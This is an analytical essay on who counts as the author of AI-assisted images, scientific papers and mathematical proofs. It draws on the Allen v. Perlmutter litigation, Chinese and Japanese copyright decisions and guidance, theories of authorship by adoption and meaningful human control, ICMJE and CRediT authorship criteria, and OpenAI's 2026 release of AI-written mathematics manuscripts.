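The dispute over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* is the first to require an American court to review the Copyright Office's position on prompting. Jason Allen made the picture in 2022 with the image generator Midjourney. By his account, he asked for women in Victorian dresses performing opera on a stage, put space helmets on them, and added an audience and a window onto the world outside. The picture won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair.

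Allen applied to register it in September 2022, named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. The Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked for his prompts. He refused to disclose them, and later compared doing so to explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works. He said only that the prompts covered matters such as subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and period.

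He said he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced a grid of four pictures each time, or about 2,500 candidates in all. He also used a "variations" feature that generates four new pictures similar in style and composition to one the user has picked. Once he had an acceptable picture, he enlarged it, corrected flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with a program called Gigapixel AI.

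The examiner thought the edited picture showed "new creative authorship" by Allen. The Office was willing to consider registering his own contributions if he provided a brief statement disclaiming the Midjourney image. Allen declined because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. The Office refused registration and rejected two requests to reconsider. It now says he could probably have registered the work if he had agreed to the disclaimer.

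Allen sued in September 2024 and asked for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) in August 2025. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* sets out his arguments:

- Copyright requires only a slight degree of creativity. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his remark that the picture "literally won a state art competition".
- *Sarony* turned on the photographer's creative choices, not on his use of a machine.
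- The Copyright Act does not restrict the tools an author may use, and Congress meant it to encourage new works.
- The Office built its test, which looks for the "traditional elements of authorship", out of a remark that the head of the Office made in 1965.
- Photographers may own lucky shots, and courts have never asked whether they had sufficient control over the result.
- The Office's own summary of his prompts, which mentions genre, tone, colour and style, shows that he had substantial creative control.

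Allen also argued that the Office's test narrows the constitutional meaning of "author". Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting him, arguing that copyright law has to accommodate new ways of creating things.

The government replied in January 2026 and asked the court to rule in its favour. It said Allen had misunderstood the refusal, because the Office had found that Midjourney, not Allen, was the source of the underlying image, and had never found the picture unoriginal. The government's lawyers compared him to a collector who gives an artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. They also quoted his own motion, which said he had "refined this idea over 600 times", as an unintended admission that his prompts expressed an idea.

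The two sides agree that under *Sarony* an author may use a machine, but they disagree about whether prompting resembles Sarony's staging of the Wilde portrait. The government noted that Allen had not claimed to have specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the light sources. It answered the argument about lucky photographs with *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, which Allen had cited. The court in that case held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the subjects' pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

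Much of the government's evidence came from Midjourney's instructions to users. The company advised short, simple prompts, stated that "anything you leave out will be randomized" and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The record also included twelve green owl-shaped pitchers generated from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which differed in shape, shade and eye colour. Another request, for a white bunny with low ears, produced several with high ears and one with an ear missing.

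These examples are good evidence that a short prompt does not determine a picture. They are weaker evidence about Allen, whose prompts may have been far more specific than "celadon owl pitcher". But Allen caused that gap by keeping his prompts secret. The government could fairly add that no written description covers every feature of a complicated scene, so Midjourney must have supplied some of them.

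The government's account of the 624 attempts is more open to question. It saw no indication that the first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney processed the last one, and said Allen could only accept or reject a whole image at each stage. Yet the same brief describes the variations feature, which carried the style and composition of a chosen picture over into the next four. Allen may also have learned from the earlier prompts what to write next. Neither point makes him the author of the details, but the process probably depended less on chance than the government suggests.

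*Allen v. Perlmutter*, before Judge William Martinez in Colorado, was still undecided in the latest accounts. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* page lists no ruling, and Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) treated the case as pending on 7 July.

A decision may settle less than either side hopes. The court must decide whether the Office acted lawfully on the information it had at the time, so details Allen gave only in his lawsuit may not help him. The government also argues that the court cannot order the Office to register the picture. If Allen wins, the Office might only have to reconsider his application. The ruling will also concern a tool from 2022, which worked very differently from the editing systems people use now.

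### Chinese courts and intellectual investment

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li had made a portrait of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted it online. Liu removed Li's watermark and used the portrait without permission to illustrate a poem. The Beijing Internet Court found that Li owned the copyright and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about 70 US dollars).

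The judges accepted that Li had neither drawn the lines nor told the software exactly how to draw them. But Li had chosen the prompts that described the woman and set the parameters that affected the composition. After seeing the first picture, Li added prompts and adjusted the parameters until the result was satisfactory. The court held that these steps reflected Li's own aesthetic choices and judgment. The US Copyright Office compares an image generator to a commissioned artist, but the Beijing judges regarded it as a tool, because the software has no will of its own and cannot be an author.

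The reasoning in *Li v. Liu* supports a judgment-based test. The court described Li's contribution as an "intellectual investment", and Chinese courts sometimes speak of creative labour, phrases that could suggest an effort-based test. But the court excluded "mechanical" intellectual work, such as following a fixed order or formula that would lead different people to the same result. Someone could work hard on such a task for a week without earning copyright. "Investment" here therefore means choices that give a picture its individual character, and the revisions mattered as evidence of those choices.

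A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, reached a similar result in a case about a picture of a half-heart on a city waterfront, whose reflection in the water completes the heart. Lin had made the picture with Midjourney, revising the prompts, and then edited it in Photoshop. The court awarded Lin 10,000 yuan against a company that had copied the picture online. It rejected Lin's claim over a real half-heart installation because the installation shared only the idea of a half-heart with the picture. Chinese law thus separates ideas from expression, as American law does, but the Changshu court found enough of Lin's expression in the picture to protect it.

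Chinese courts do not protect every prompted picture. In the butterfly-chair case, a designer named Feng used Midjourney to create pictures of a translucent children's chair shaped like a butterfly, then sued over similar chairs that a company was selling. Feng could not reproduce the pictures for the court and had no original record of how they were made. The Zhangjiagang court was not satisfied that Feng had made individual choices beyond supplying some simple prompts, and it dismissed the claim.

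In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, demanded the same kind of evidence in a case about a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. The claimant had no records from the time of creation and offered a later simulation of the process instead. The court rejected the claim. It expected anyone claiming copyright in an AI-generated picture to explain their creative thinking and provide evidence of their prompts and of how they selected and modified the results.

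These rulings are compatible with *Li v. Liu*, but they make it much less generous in practice. Someone who made hundreds of careful revisions may lose if they deleted the history, even though ten saved revisions might have been enough. That seems harsh, but a court that accepted a history reconstructed afterward would have trouble telling real choices from invented ones. China has no American-style system of binding precedent, so other courts may decide similar cases differently.

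### Japan and the 20,000 prompts

In November 2025, police in Chiba prefecture, Japan, referred a man to prosecutors on suspicion of copying another man's AI-generated picture for a book cover without permission. The creator made the picture with Stable Diffusion and, according to the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper, said he had used more than 20,000 prompts. That is the largest number claimed in any of these disputes. The police concluded that the picture was a copyrighted work.

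A referral passes the evidence to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges. It does not bind a court and is weak evidence of what Japanese law requires. Newspaper reports emphasised the number of prompts, which made the case appear to support authorship based on effort.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, published its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* in 2024. The *General Understanding* states that a person who uses AI as a tool can be an author if they intend to create something and contribute creatively to it. The Agency assesses that contribution by considering the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts and the person's selection among outputs. Detailed instructions that specify creative expression make authorship more likely, but instructions that contain only ideas do not, even if they are long.

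The guidance states that the number of attempts does not by itself affect whether a person has made a creative contribution. The number can matter in combination with the instructions, if the person looks at each output and revises the prompt in response. The 20,000 prompts could therefore support the Chiba creator's claim, but only if they record that process. At one minute each, they would have taken him over 330 hours, but a script that shuffled adjectives could submit the same number without his involvement.

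The Japanese guidance lies between the American and Chinese positions. Like the US Copyright Office, the Agency gives no credit for repetition alone, but it accepts, as the Office does not, that revising prompts in response to the output may make the user an author. This is close to what the Beijing court found in *Li v. Liu*. All three reject the effort-based criterion, but they disagree about whether directing a machine's expression can count as expressing something oneself.

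### What prompt records can prove

*Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* advises people who create with AI to keep careful records, since more human input at every step improves the chance of copyright. This is sensible advice in all three countries, but extensive records are not necessarily persuasive. A bare list of prompts proves that an account submitted certain words at certain times. It does not show who or what wrote them, since a chatbot can also write prompts, or what the person was responding to.

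A record that keeps every output next to its prompt is much more informative. Suppose the eleventh picture shows a singer facing the audience, the twelfth prompt asks for her to turn towards the window, and she does so in the twelfth picture and every later one. A court can then see a particular choice and a corresponding feature in the final work. It could not see this connection in six hundred prompts that only alternate between "beautiful" and "stunning".

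Even a matching change could be a coincidence, because many generators produce a different picture each time. Some let the user fix a number called a seed, which sets the random starting point. With the same seed, the same prompt gives nearly the same picture, at least in some versions of Midjourney. A claimant could keep the seed and settings constant and run the prompt with and without the disputed instruction. If the singer turns only when the instruction is present, the instruction probably caused the turn. Li did something similar in the Beijing case by showing that changes to individual prompts and parameters led to different pictures.

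This would test counterfactual influence, but it has limits. A fixed seed makes a picture repeatable, but the system still supplies everything the prompt leaves open. A company may also withdraw the model version the claimant used, and then nobody can run the comparison. For that reason, records from the time of creation are safer, especially if they include the model version, the seed and the rejected pictures.

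A prompt log may show that someone rejected a picture at 9.14 and asked for a darker sky at 9.15, but not whether they thought the sky spoiled the mood or were trying words at random. A short note written at the time, or a consistent pattern in what they rejected, would be better evidence of their reasons than an explanation prepared for a lawsuit. Allen may have had good reasons for many of his 624 attempts, but the Office could not compare even his final prompt with the picture that prompt produced.

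## When choosing an AI output counts as judgment

Some people type a few words into an image generator, pick one of the pictures it produces and revise nothing. This is the hardest case for the judgment-based criterion. Picking may take two seconds, but the person may have compared every picture and chosen for a good reason, and a different judgment would have led to a different picture. That seems to satisfy all three conditions for judgment, even though almost everything in the picture came from the software.

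### Authorship by adoption

The copyright theory of authorship by adoption supports crediting the person who selects an output, because it holds that a person becomes the author of an unplanned result by accepting it as their own. The theory goes back to *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc. et al* (1951), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit about mezzotints (a type of engraved print) of old master paintings. The defendants had copied the prints and argued that nobody could hold copyright in them, because anyone was free to copy the original paintings.

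Judge Jerome Frank rejected this argument because the engravers' versions differed enough from the paintings. There was evidence that the engravers had not meant to imitate the paintings exactly, but Frank added that accidental differences would also have been enough. A copyist with bad eyesight, or one startled by a clap of thunder, might produce an unintended variation and "may adopt it as his and copyright it". In a footnote, Frank retold Plutarch's story of a painter who could not depict the foam around a horse's mouth until he threw a sponge in a rage and the splash produced the effect he wanted. Frank did not need the point about accidents to decide the case, so it carries less authority than the rest of the ruling.

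Applied to AI images, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An author need not have planned every feature of a work.
2. An author who notices an unplanned feature and decides to keep it makes that feature part of the plan.
3. Someone who accepts an unexpected picture from an image generator makes the same kind of decision.
4. That person is therefore the author of the picture.

Several organisations made versions of this argument to the US Copyright Office, though few used the phrase "authorship by adoption". The International Center for Law & Economics, for example, said that people make creative decisions, and so act as authors, when they frame a request, choose how to develop the results and decide that one is satisfactory.

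Ginsburg and Budiardjo (2019), in *Authors and Machines*, agree that an author can fill a gap in the plan for a work by adopting an accident. If a painter spills paint on a seaside landscape and prefers it that way, the finished picture is still the painter's. But they deny that accepting a picture made by someone or something else is the same kind of decision. In their view, an author must both conceive the work and carry it out, or control how others carry it out. Plutarch's painter did not expect the sponge to produce foam, but he threw it himself while making the painting.

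They illustrate this with a police officer who searches thousands of security-camera images for a good likeness of a suspect. If choosing an image were enough for authorship, the officer would become its author on finding it. An officer who selected several images might have copyright in the selection as a compilation, but not in the images themselves.

Ginsburg and Budiardjo also object that treating people as authors of works they adopted but had no part in making would give them rights in ideas. The law professor Daniel Gervais gave the US Copyright Office an example. Suppose he walks into a gallery that specialises in paintings of the African savanna, looking for an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance, and finds one. He has brought only an idea, which copyright does not protect. If recognising the match made him the author, he would own the painter's expression of that idea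 merely because he had the same idea. The Office agreed that adoption does not by itself give someone copyright in an AI-generated picture.

The gallery example is persuasive partly because the painter already has a claim to the picture. An AI-generated picture may have no rival claimant, and it would not exist without the user's request. Ginsburg and Budiardjo discuss a harder example from law professor Alan Durham. An artist notices a pattern on the floor of a hardware store, where customers have dripped paint for generations. She buys that section and hangs it in her gallery. Durham thinks she might claim copyright because the choice reflects her taste and the public benefits from her singling out the pattern. Ginsburg and Budiardjo reply that a court must first ask whether she made the thing, however useful it might be to reward her.

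Their reply fits American copyright law, but the artist may still deserve credit. Nobody else had seen anything in that floor, so a gallery can credit her with finding the pattern without saying that she made it, much as a magazine can credit a picture editor who took none of the photographs. The objection about rights in ideas is also about property. If Gervais owned the elephant painting's copyright, he could stop other people from copying it, but a friend who praises his judgment takes away nobody's freedom. The judgment-based criterion can therefore credit a person for choosing a picture without crediting them for everything in it.

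### Pollock's paint and the photographer's camera

Defenders of AI authorship often point out that recognised artists leave things to chance too. Several people who wrote to the US Copyright Office mentioned Jackson Pollock, who poured and splattered paint, or wildlife photographers who set up a camera and wait for an animal to walk past.

Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly where the paint would land, but he chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of the texture and where each addition went, and carried out these choices with his own body. The US Copyright Office regarded this control as the important difference between his paintings and AI images.

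The photographer controls less of what appears in the picture. Ginsburg and Budiardjo discuss several versions of a story about David Slater, the nature photographer whose camera a macaque used to take the "monkey selfie". In one imaginary version, Slater places his camera in the jungle, chooses the settings, starts a timer that releases the shutter at intervals, and never comes back. A rival later finds the camera and picks one of its pictures for a magazine.

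Ginsburg and Budiardjo conclude that Slater is the author of pictures he has never seen and that the rival is not, however good the rival's eye. Slater's conception was a plan for a process that specified the camera, lens, place and time. Courts have treated real accidents the same way. In 1963, Abraham Zapruder meant to take home movies of a presidential motorcade and happened to film the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The court that later dealt with the film did not question his authorship. If this is right, adopting a result is neither necessary nor sufficient for being its author.

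Someone who uses an image generator could reply, with some justification, that a prompt and parameters are also a plan for a process. But the photographer's plan determines more of the picture. Once the camera is in place, its position and lens fix the viewpoint and framing, whichever animal turns up. When a prompt is short, the generator supplies the viewpoint and framing as well as the animal.

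The Office preferred to compare picking an AI output to curating a "living garden". That phrase comes from *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, in which an appeals court denied copyright in the artist Chapman Kelley's wildflower beds because most of what visitors saw came from nature. Critics of the ruling argue that Kelley had studied seed and wind patterns and prepared the soil to produce particular patterns of colour. If so, he had much more control over the result than someone who types a one-line prompt and picks one of four images.

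That person may be more like Agnieszka Kurant, an artist who gives termites coloured crystals, which they build into mounds of those colours. Ginsburg and Budiardjo think copyright law would probably treat the mounds as having no author, because Kurant contributes the colours but does not control the shapes.

### Control through reasons

These comparisons concern control over the physical making of a work. Philosophers have developed another account, in which control depends on whether a system responds to people's reasons. It grew out of the debate over weapons that can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons but had no detailed theory of what that meant.

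Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person's presence is not enough for meaningful human control, since that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also argued that someone can control a system from a distance or through decisions made in advance.

They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may know that he ought to go outside and help someone, yet be unable to do it. His behaviour does not respond to a reason that he himself accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the process is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these ideas into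 two necessary conditions for control over a technical system:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- **Tracing:** At least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it.

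Tracking is a stricter condition than causation. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes it as a system's capacity to vary its behaviour with the reasons, intentions and goals of the people in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, under which a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false.

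One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but it was responding to snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

An image generator can produce the right picture in a similarly shallow way. Cao gives the example of a user who asks for a cat in boots and gets one. The system appears to have followed the request, but its default style may have determined everything else about the picture. Suppose the user wanted the boots to make the cat look poor. A cat in gleaming new boots would match the prompt but not the reason for it. The user could pick the shabbiest of four cats, but that would not make the system responsive to the user's reason.

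Tracing is easier to satisfy, because a user who publishes a picture can usually understand what the generator does and expect to answer for the result. But satisfying it does not prove judgment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that even someone who knowingly settles an important matter by a coin toss must accept responsibility for the outcome.

### Reasons that form during the work

A military commander should know which targets are lawful before launching a weapon. Artists often discover what they want only when they see it, so a system that followed their original reasons perfectly might produce the wrong picture. Cao therefore revises the tracking condition for creative work. The revised version, which Cao calls dynamic-reflexive tracking, has four conditions:

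- The creator's reasons can form and change during the work, for example in response to an unexpected picture.
- The creator evaluates these changes and accepts, rejects or rethinks them, instead of passively absorbing whatever the system produces.
- The reasons alter later choices and the direction of the work.
- The creator can reject an output in a way that affects what happens next, and can start in a direction that the system has not offered.

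Cao also keeps a modest version of tracing, in which someone must understand what the AI contributed and be able to answer for the most important choices.

Authorship by adoption covers only part of this. Plutarch's painter met the first two conditions because he found something he had not planned and accepted it. Cao also asks what accepting it changed in the rest of the work.

Suppose two designers, Ines and Tom, each need a cover for a novel about a lighthouse keeper's widow. They enter the same prompt with the same settings and get the same four pictures. Both had imagined a lit lighthouse, but both pick the one picture where it is dark. Tom likes it best and sends it to the printer. Ines realises that a dark lighthouse suits a story that begins after the keeper's death. She asks for a new version with dark windows in the cottage and a single lantern on the beach, and turns down two attractive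 pictures in which the lighthouse is lit again.

Ines satisfies all four of Cao's conditions. She formed her reason when she saw the picture, then thought about it and accepted it. That reason determined what she then asked for and refused, and the lantern was her own idea. Tom may satisfy the conditions about forming and accepting reasons, if the picture changed his view of what the cover should be and he was content with the change. But his choice had no effect on any later picture, and he only chose from what the generator offered.

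The account is less convincing if Ines also stops after the first round. Her cover is then identical to Tom's, and her reason has affected only the choice itself. On a strict reading of Cao's conditions, she would get no credit because there was no later work for her reason to change. That seems too harsh, since she was free to refuse all four pictures and would have done so if the lighthouse had been lit in every one. Her judgment therefore decided whether the book would have this cover, which is enough for the judgment-based criterion. The effect on later rounds is better treated as strong evidence of judgment than as a requirement for it.

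### Taste that cannot be put into words

Tom may have exercised judgment too. An experienced designer can see at once that a picture works without being able to say why. In Cao's view, such taste can still count as judgment if it shows consistently in the person's choices.

This is a good reply for someone who makes many choices. If a picture editor keeps rejecting sentimental photographs, a colleague can infer the standard even if the editor never states it. The reply helps Tom much less, because a single choice cannot form a pattern. A colleague could show him the same four pictures a week later in a different order, or new sets that vary one feature at a time. If he kept choosing the dark lighthouse, he was probably responding to something in the picture. Consistency would still not be enough, since a program that always selects the darkest picture is also consistent. Cao also expects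 judgment to remain open to later reflection, so Tom should at least be willing to reconsider if the novelist tells him that the lighthouse stays lit throughout the book.

Reasons that can be put into words may also fail to settle a choice. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons do not always point to one best option, and that this causes difficulties for both tracking and tracing. Ines might find two pictures of a dark lighthouse, one bleak and one peaceful, and have no better reason to choose one than the other. Her reasons would then explain why she rejected the remaining pictures, but not why she chose the bleak one over the peaceful one.

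This problem seems less serious in art than in the hiring decisions Kozlovski discusses, where a rejected applicant can demand a reason. Ines can deserve credit for narrowing the options even if her final choice was arbitrary. Choosing the bleak picture may also give her a reason for a later decision, such as making the lettering plainer. This fits Cao's view that reasons can form during the work.

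### Reasons invented afterwards

People can easily invent reasons to support a claim of authorship by adoption, especially because they accept the result only after seeing it. Tom could hear Ines explain the dark lighthouse and repeat her explanation in an interview, and it would fit his cover as well as hers.

Cao replies that a real reason, unlike an invented one, affected the work as it developed. This distinction is right but hard to apply to a single choice, because the picture would be the same whether the reason was real or invented later. Ines has better evidence that her reason was real in the longer version of the story, where she rejected two attractive pictures because the lighthouse was lit. That would have been odd if she had made up the reason later.

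Cao also suggests questions for creators to ask themselves, modelled on those investors ask company founders. One is what kind of output they would reject even if it were visually impressive. The answer is more informative if they give it before seeing the next set of pictures, when they cannot yet adjust it to suit one they like. But Cao does not present these questions as a strict test of authorship, and nobody has yet validated the account as a way to measure creative control. To validate it, researchers would need to compare what people say about their choices with what they kept, rejected and changed.

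### Systems that steer preferences

An AI system may partly shape its user's taste. Cao describes a "preference-locking loop", in which a system uses a person's past choices to predict what they will like, then offers similar pictures. Each picture the user accepts gives the system more data for the next prediction. The system may correctly record that someone used to like blue without representing any reason to use blue in the present picture.

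Cao's reply relies on the person's ability to question and reject such influence. Personalisation can even help if it makes a system respond better to the user's needs, but it becomes a problem when it leaves no room for surprise or disagreement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly list subliminal persuasion and strong nudging among the influences that can stop a decision from being a person's own.

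This is Cao's least satisfactory reply. Someone whose taste has shifted gradually can reflect honestly on a picture and still approve of it, because they judge it by a taste the system helped to form. Reflection therefore offers limited protection. Being able to redirect the work offers more, but only to a person who can imagine an alternative the system has not shown them.

Users could test whether a generator is steering their choices by trying one with no record of those choices, or by asking for pictures unlike the ones they usually accept. If Tom's history were full of dark, empty landscapes, his choice of the dark lighthouse would be weak evidence of judgment, however often he repeated it, because a generator that kept feeding his past preferences back to him would produce the same consistency. The evidence would be stronger if he chose a bright, crowded picture for a different novel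 because that novel was about a harbour festival.

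## Authorship of AI-assisted science and mathematics

Scientists who sign a paper promise that it is accurate, unlike a designer who signs a book cover. Other people may treat patients or prove further theorems because they trust the paper. The list of authors therefore matters to readers as well as employers, because readers need to know who must answer for mistakes.

### Four conditions for authorship

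Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to meet four conditions. Some call for effort or judgment, while others concern answerability, the duty to respond when someone questions the work.

| Condition | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| A substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data | Judgment, although acquiring data can be mostly effort |
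| Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content | Judgment, plus effort for whoever writes the draft |
| Final approval of the version for publication | Answerability, since a person can approve a paper without assessing it |
| Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work | Answerability |

The fourth condition requires an author to make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity, but the author does not have to be able to explain every part of the paper.

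Under the ICMJE rules, raising money, general supervision of a research group and editing the text are not enough by themselves to make someone an author, however much effort they take. An editor who spent three weeks rewriting every sentence, or a nurse who looked after a trial's patients for five years, could appear only in the acknowledgements. But a brief contribution can qualify. Suppose an epidemiologist sees in one afternoon that a trial needs a different comparison group, and the team redesigns it. If she later finds a flaw in the draft, approves the corrected version and agrees to be accountable for the work, she has met all four ICMJE conditions for authorship in perhaps two days.

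Data collection is less clear. ICMJE's first condition for authorship includes acquiring data, but the committee also gives "collected data" as an example of a contribution to acknowledge. People who collected data qualify as authors only if they also meet the other conditions, so a team could deny them authorship by never showing them the manuscript. ICMJE therefore recommends that everyone who meets the first condition get the chance to help review, draft and approve the paper. Some journals are stricter. *Authorship Criteria*, the policy of the Pakistani medical journal PAFMJ, excludes people who collected data without contributing intellectually.

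ICMJE also tells authors not to list chatbots as co-authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors who used AI for writing must say so in the acknowledgements, and those who used it to collect data, analyse data or make figures must say so in the methods section. In January 2026, according to Erkmen et al., the committee added a separate section on AI. This section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, asks reviewers and editors as well as authors to disclose which tool they used and why.

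These rules bar chatbots from authorship but do not settle which humans qualify as authors. Suppose a doctor gives a chatbot a public dataset and asks for a publishable finding. The chatbot proposes a hypothesis, analyses the data and writes the paper, and the doctor reads it critically for an hour and submits it. The doctor can meet the last three conditions, but the only contribution that could count towards the first is the request, which contained no hypothesis. On a strict reading of the conditions, the doctor's paper has no author, much as the chemist's molecule may have no inventor under patent law. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) calls the ban on AI authors defensible but notes that it leaves open how to credit the human when a machine generated much of the manuscript.

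### Contributor roles

Some journals also publish what each person did, often using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT). Its 14 roles include conceptualisation, software, formal analysis, validation, funding acquisition and writing the original draft. CRediT does not rank these roles or use them to decide who is an author. Someone who raised the money can be listed alongside someone who had the main idea, even though raising money alone does not qualify a person for authorship under the ICMJE criteria.

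An employer looking for a programmer can learn more from a list of CRediT roles than from a list of names. But the roles describe kinds of work, and AI makes it harder to infer from them what a person did. A researcher who asked an agent for a program might claim the software role, and so might a colleague who wrote every line by hand. The validation role could cover weeks of checking or a glance at the output. CRediT has no separate role for deciding what to ask a machine or for rejecting what it returns. The physicist in Nguyen's project made a decisive contribution by asking what the number 0.27 represented, which a label such as "software" or "supervision" would not show.

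*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes CRediT-AIR, an extension of CRediT that would record how much AI was involved at each stage of the research and how autonomously it worked. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends standard categories for AI contributions and a named human responsible for verifying each one. Naming a verifier would be more useful to a journal that needs to know whom to ask when something goes wrong, while CRediT-AIR would be more useful to an employer who wants to know how much of the programming a candidate did. Neither would show whether the person judged well, and a verifier can accept responsibility without checking the work.

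### The case for and against AI authors

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, also opposes listing AI systems as authors. Prospectiva's journal policy, *Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, follows this position, stating that AI tools cannot initiate original research without human direction, cannot be accountable for it, and cannot legally hold copyright.

The argument about initiating research depends on what current systems can do, so it may not last. The copyright argument is weak because American law gives no copyright in papers that federal scientists write as part of their jobs, and journals still list those scientists as authors. The case therefore depends mostly on accountability.

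*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) discusses Levy's 2025 argument that often nobody can answer for the whole of a highly collaborative paper. If journals still accept the human contributors as authors, they need a better reason to exclude AI than its inability to answer for the whole. One option Levy considers is to require responsibility only for one's own intellectual contribution. *When disclosure rules are not enough* develops a similar condition, "authorial warrant", under which contributors must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims within their own part.

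Requiring authors to be able to explain their work may exclude some people more reliably than it excludes AI systems. A model can sometimes explain a lemma it produced better than the person who prompted it. The better argument against AI authors is that they cannot bear the consequences of being wrong. A researcher who knows that a university can dismiss them for inventing data has a reason to be careful, but nobody can hold a model accountable in that way.

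King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes giving credit for causal intellectual contribution and treating legal responsibility separately. King worked on Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A person who did all this would easily have met ICMJE's first condition for authorship.

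King's proposal is more honest than concealing where a paper's main idea came from, which misleads readers. But a paper can disclose the source without naming a machine as an author. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites the sociologist Robert Merton's argument that recognition from peers is the only reward science has to give. People work for that recognition, but a company can run a model without offering it any. The proposal may matter more for the human authors, who should get less credit for an idea if a machine supplied it.

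In other projects, the same standard favours the human. Nguyen argues that credit should reflect "irreplaceability, not volume", because the agent did most of the work on the physics software but the physicist made all the decisive judgments. Nguyen would leave authorship with the supervising human until agents can question their own approach unprompted and defend their answers. This argument depends on what the human contributed, so it does not automatically apply to a project in which the machine found the solution after one prompt.

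### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have traditionally expected more of authors than ICMJE does. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, lists among the discipline's values that results have specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), adds that authors should understand the argument and have verified it themselves. AGMAI's nine unpaid members formed the group after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board.

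On 6 October 2026, a week after AGMAI published its recommendations, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, and results took about three hours of computing on average. A human edited one manuscript, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable.

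OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

The person who typed a prompt did very little by the effort-based criterion. Under the judgment-based criterion, credit depends on whether people also posed the problem, checked the proof or explained it.

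### What posing the problem earns

Many of the problems came from people who had no part in the release. Mathematicians often name a good problem after the person who posed it, but they do not make that person an author of the solution. Courtade and Kumar, for example, deserve credit for asking which yes-or-no summary of a string of bits reveals most about a noisy copy of it, whoever answers the question. Several groups have now proved the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, and OpenAI's collection contains another proof.

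Someone who copies a known conjecture into a prompt has done less than the person who posed it. Patent law would treat such a prompt as a goal, not as conception. Choosing a promising problem can take judgment, but a company that tries 4,000 problems and makes progress on 372 has not shown much judgment about any particular one. AGMAI asks AI companies to explain how they chose their problems and how many comparable ones their models failed to solve, which would help outsiders assess how much judgment went into the choice.

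Some mathematicians think people should never hand over the choice of questions to AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of geometers write that mathematicians must decide which questions are important and remain the only judges of whether a result is interesting. This is a view about what people ought to do, and it doesn't show that machines are unable to make these judgments.

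In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan classified 24 recent AI-assisted results, or parts of results, in information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression). Humans formulated the main question in every case. The sample is illustrative, and Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that researchers might be reluctant to disclose that a machine found the question.

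### What checking the proof earns

A computer can do part of the checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts included Lean code. This is good evidence that formal checking is worthwhile, though someone still has to find out what the computer checked.

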